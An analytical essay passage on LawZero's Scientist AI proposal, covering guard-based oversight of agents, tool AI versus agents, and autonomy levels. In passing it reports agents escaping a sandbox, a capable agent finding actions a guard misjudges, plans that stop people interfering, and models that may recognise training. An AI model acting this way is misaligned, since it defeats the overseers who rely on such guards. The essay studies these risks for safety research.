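R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how inaccurate they are. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

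The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That number is only an illustration, and the proof doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. If 1% of predictors wrongly believed that a certain kind of manipulation was harmless, that 1% might make all 10,000 errors. The paper replies that a shared mistake that happens to serve a harmful plan should be rare. This is plausible but untested.

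Nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, planted instructions or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. Most of the harm in the cases of 2025 and 2026 came through one of these.

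### Guarding a bank transfer

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI to check what agents do. In their 2025 design, Scientist AI estimates the probability that an action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible meaning of the rule, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the accounts agent from the earlier example has read the email about the supplier's new bank account and proposes to pay £40,000 into it. The guard assigns a 92% probability to the supplier really having changed banks and 8% to a fraudster having written the email. An employee can phone the supplier on the number already on file, which costs about £20 in time. It makes sense to block the payment and call whenever the expected loss from paying is more than £20, so the threshold is a 0.05% probability of fraud (20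 ÷ 40,000).

The guard blocks the payment and the employee calls the supplier. Suppose a genuine supplier would confirm the change 99% of the time, while a fraudster could arrange a false confirmation 0.5% of the time. After a confirmation, the probability of fraud falls to 0.04%.

| Evidence | Probability of fraud | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only | 8% | £3,200 | Block and call the supplier |
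| Email and confirmation by phone | 0.04% | £18 | Pay |

The guard only returns a number and needs no access to the company's money. An ordinary program does the blocking. The agent still saves time on most invoices, and the employee deals with the few that look suspicious.

A guard can fail even if every estimate is accurate. If the agent makes 1,000 payments that each carry a fraud risk of just under 0.05%, the chance that at least one is fraudulent is about 39% (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The 2026 paper acknowledges that individually acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable risk. It suggests a budget for total risk but leaves the details to later work.

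That paper also changes the rule so that the guard compares the odds of harm if an action goes ahead with the odds if the agent does nothing, and blocks the action if the odds rise too much. An increase from 0.001% to 0.1% counts about the same as one from 0.1% to 9%, because the odds rise about a hundredfold in both cases. The rule also treats doing nothing as safe. That is reasonable for a payment, which can usually wait, but not for a security agent's request to disconnect an infected server.

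The estimates will sometimes be wrong as well. A capable agent might find actions that the guard misjudges, especially if it was rewarded in training for getting actions approved. Bengio's answer is that the guard must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He and his colleagues would also lower the threshold when the guard is unsure of its estimate. Both measures are sensible, but the first is very expensive and the second blocks more actions that are harmless.

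Companies already use simpler guards, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A good test would be to give Scientist AI and the classifier the same commands and see whether Scientist AI catches more harmful commands without blocking more harmless work.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero can't yet run that test with a full Scientist AI. It began with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. According to TRT World, Bengio said the plan was to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI developers to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

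LawZero's immediate goal is to build the guard, a tool that could be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The 2025 paper proposed making an early version by fine-tuning an existing language model, and training a Scientist AI from scratch later. That early version would have weaker guarantees because its underlying model would still have learned by imitating people.

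Most of the research listed on LawZero's website is theoretical. The one set of experiments there used existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked it which one. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might recognise that it is being trained. This is relevant to whether models could behave differently during training, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI works.

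The 2026 safety paper describes what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for it. It lists testing its assumptions as future work. At the end of July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper argues this only for the predictor, where honest answers are also the accurate ones. There are no results on whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as an agent that cost the same to train.

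### Limiting autonomy instead

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, take a more limited position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk to people rises as users give up control. They oppose only fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, but say the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on what those people do.

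The paper grades systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, its output determines which fixed path the program follows, which tools it uses, and whether it takes another step. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

At the lowest level, a model summarizes the supplier's email for the clerk. At a slightly higher level, it sorts the email into "invoices" or "account changes". An agent that looks up records and decides when it has finished is higher still, and one that writes its own program to change the payment system is at the top. A company could stop at the sorting level and still save its staff some time.

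This position is easier to put into practice than Bengio's because it needs no new kind of AI. Its difficulty is the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run their own code, and they stay outside the definition only while their constraints hold. OpenAI's agents were meant to stay inside a sandbox, so a company could have believed it was following the rule until the agents got out. Keeping a person in control can also provide little protection in practice, as when the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

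### Tool AI and the case for agents

The idea of a powerful AI that only advises people is much older than LawZero. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He proposed "tool AI" instead and compared it to Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car.

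Karnofsky's tool and an agent could do the same calculation to find which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. The user can reject the plan or ask for another.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tool AIs for two reasons. Agents act faster because nobody has to read and approve each step, so a business that uses them will beat one that waits for people. They should also become more intelligent. A system has to choose which examples to learn from, how much computing to use on a problem and what to try next. These choices are actions too, and a system that learns to make them well will give better answers than one that can't make them.

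If Gwern is right, even people who want only good advice have a reason to build an agent. Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox fits this. It worked much better once the models could run tests, though the models had also improved. According to TIME, the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024, as developers rewarded models for sequences of actions that solved a problem. TIME doesn't separate the effect of that training from other improvements.

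Bengio and colleagues accept part of this argument. Their system would choose which explanations to consider and suggest which experiments to do, but it would make both choices to reduce uncertainty. For example, an experiment is worth doing if two equally likely theories predict opposite results, but it can't help choose between them if they predict the same result. People would decide whether to run the experiment. The 2026 paper also proposes letting a separate program search databases or run code for the predictor, provided this makes the current answer more accurate.

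This is a good reply to Gwern's second reason, because choosing what to learn doesn't require a preference about what happens in the world. But Bengio and colleagues rule out training the predictor on the results of its own actions, which may be one of the best ways to make it more capable. How much capability the predictor would lose is untested. Their reply also does little about speed, since someone still has to act on the predictor's advice.

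### What agents add to productivity

A 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, shows how useful that speed can be. A port rewrites an existing program for another language or system. This one covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is about 48,700 lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, the engineer would have needed 27 working weeks just to read the code. With a passive model, somebody would also have had to copy code and errors back and forth. If every 500 lines needed three ten-minute rounds of pasting, testing and reporting errors, this would have taken about 535 hours, or 13 working weeks. A program could do the pasting and testing, but a model that revises its work in response to those tests is then part of an agent.

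Porting suits an agent unusually well because the agent can use the original program to check what the new one should do. Most software work has no such reference. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the port's success. We also can't tell from one successful project how often such projects fail.

In a broader study with more modest results, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. This may be because writing code is only part of the work. If coding made up 36% of the work behind each release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30% (1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30). Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what went wrong. Some of the extra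 activity may also be code that nobody needed.

The 30% figure is a better guide to the general benefit of agents than the Bun port, and it suggests that a company without them would lose less than the most impressive demonstrations imply. But a rival that releases 30% more software still has a large advantage, and the loss would be greater in work where speed matters most, such as reconstructing an attack while it is happening.

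### How an answering system becomes an agent

Scientist AI returns only probabilities, but a short program could turn it into an agent. The program could list 50 possible next steps, query Scientist AI for the probability that each would lead to some goal, and carry out the step with the highest probability. It would then include the result in its next queries and repeat. A 20-step plan would take 1,000 queries.

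Bengio and colleagues raise this problem in the 2025 paper and say that a user could cause it deliberately or by accident. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers for danger, backed by security measures and laws. These checks could work for a service that LawZero or another organization runs, but they would help much less if someone obtained the model, because that person could run it without them.

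Their other reply is that the goal would be written in a program people can read, instead of hidden inside a neural network. This would make the agent's purpose easier to see, but it wouldn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the plan most likely to achieve a harmless goal might include stopping people from interfering. The 2025 paper concedes that choosing plans by their probability of success could bring back the risks of reward-seeking agents, and relies on the guard to reject dangerous plans.

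LawZero is itself studying how to build agents around its predictor, but its safety proof doesn't cover such agents, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety case for them to future work.

### Forecasts that change events

An AI that only answers questions can also affect the world through the people who listen to it. Suppose depositors trust an AI's forecasts about their bank. If it gives a 5% chance of failure, they leave their money in, and the chance stays at 5%. If it gives a 90% chance, they rush to withdraw, and the chance rises to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have heard them, so the AI can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

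Bengio and colleagues' first solution is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has only one answer, so the model can't influence events by choosing between forecasts. But the answer doesn't tell people what will happen after the forecast is announced. In the 2026 paper, a separate program can choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts using written criteria, such as which one leads to less harm. People can then inspect the choice, but the program is still choosing what should happen to the bank.

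Neither solution has been tested in a working Scientist AI, and both deal only with the system's own influence. The 2025 paper warns that a person could use Scientist AI to design propaganda, and a model with no goal of persuading anyone could still predict which message would persuade the most voters.

### Whether others would abstain

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues agree with Gwern that competition favours agents. Companies want the profits and governments want military advantage, and a developer that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution. They hope it will be easier to agree on limits if people can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

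By late 2026 Bengio was also calling on companies, governments and the staff of AI laboratories to stop developing ever more capable systems (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

The hope behind the 2025 proposal depends on which benefits people want. If Scientist AI works as planned, it might satisfy a researcher who wants better hypotheses. It would be a poor substitute for agents at a company that wants half a million lines of code rewritten in 11 days. With Scientist AI as a guard, that company could keep its agents and would only have to pay for the extra check.

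An agreement to do without agents would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could count data centres and examine the models running in them, but they would still have to find out whether anyone had connected a permitted model to a short program that acts on its answers.
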